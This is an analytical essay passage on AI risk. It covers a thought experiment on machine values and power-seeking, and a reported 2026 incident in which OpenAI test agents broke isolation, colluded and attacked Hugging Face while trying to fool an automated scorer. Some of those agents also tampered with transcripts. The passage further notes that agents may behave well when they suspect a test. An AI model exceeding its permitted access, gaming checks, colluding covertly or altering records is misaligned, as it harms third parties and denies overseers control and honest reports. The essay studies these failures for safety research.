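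A machine that cared a little about people could still kill us all. Suppose it valued each human life as much as a million paperclips. Eight billion people would be worth 8 × 10^15 paperclips to it, which is less than a tenth of the mountain-sized heap in Häggström's kidnapping story. If it could build that heap only by killing us, it would do so. Its concern for people would protect us only if there were a limit to how much it valued other things, or if it treated killing people as forbidden regardless of the gain.

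Seeking power also needn't mean taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and all of them are too meek to object to any suggestion. Each so has absolute power over the toppings, and nobody is worse off. Conflict begins when they want different things and won't give way. Conflict with a superintelligence would presumably begin over land, energy or the off switch.

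*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects to the idea of a machine with one overriding goal. A language model has absorbed many values from the text it was trained on, and it generates its answers by sampling partly at random from plausible continuations of the conversation. On this view, no single utility function could sum up those values. That seems a fair description of a chatbot, but it applies less clearly to agents that companies have trained to keep working at one task for days.

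### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents did this to steal the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion in August.

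Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They soon worked out how to produce the answers the automatic scorer would accept, but they believed it would also check how they had got them and disqualify any agent that had cheated. (As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on any such check.) So they looked for ways to fool the scorer. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", rather than by getting answer keys. This makes sense, because the agents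 could already produce the answers and had little reason to steal them.

Of the three kinds of harm, indifference best fits the attack on Hugging Face. METR describes agents that joined in even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation. METR's account doesn't suggest that they wanted to hurt the company. It had something they thought would help them pass. The episode also looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, because agents with many different tasks all went looking for information and allies.

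The behavior of OpenAI's agents counts against one part of Thorstad's case. He had argued that examples of AI pursuing the wrong goal often rely on very simple systems, and that language models are much less prone to exploit badly specified goals because they understand what people want. But OpenAI's agents were advanced systems, and many of them spent days trying to exploit a scorer. Their behavior doesn't affect his other claim, that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment a catastrophe would need. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR's main findings don't include any attempt to gain lasting power.

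There are several reasons not to read too much into the agents' motives:

- The test asked them to break into software. An agent that has spent hours on permitted attacks may find it easier to slip into a forbidden one than an agent that books flights would.
- They were not simply selfish. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn from the results. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't obviously do this.
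- They didn't all behave alike. The forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes one that called the activity malicious and refused to take part. A commenter there wanted to know its name, so that people could honour it.
- The evidence is imperfect. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also tampered with parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. And what an agent writes while it reasons may not be what drives it.

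Even if METR is right about the motive, we don't know whether passing the test was a final goal. Training might have produced a general wish for high scores, a habit of never giving up on a task, or something that no human word describes well. Any of these could have led to the July attack, but they could lead to very different behaviour in a more powerful system.

Experiments that set an agent's goal against its instructions could separate the possibilities better than a single incident can. Researchers could give an agent a task that it can finish only by harming someone, and then change one thing at a time:

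| Reason for the harm | If the instructions clearly forbid it | If the harm no longer helps with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | It stops | It probably stops |
| Indifference | It continues, unless disobeying has a cost | It stops |
| Malice | It continues | It continues |

An agent that suspected a test might behave well in every column, so the researchers would have to make the situation convincing.

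The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic has described agents that escaped from their test environments to cheat. METR wants companies to systematically record these cases and investigate the worst of them, ideally with independent researchers, to learn what the agents' motives were and how training and deployment gave rise to them.
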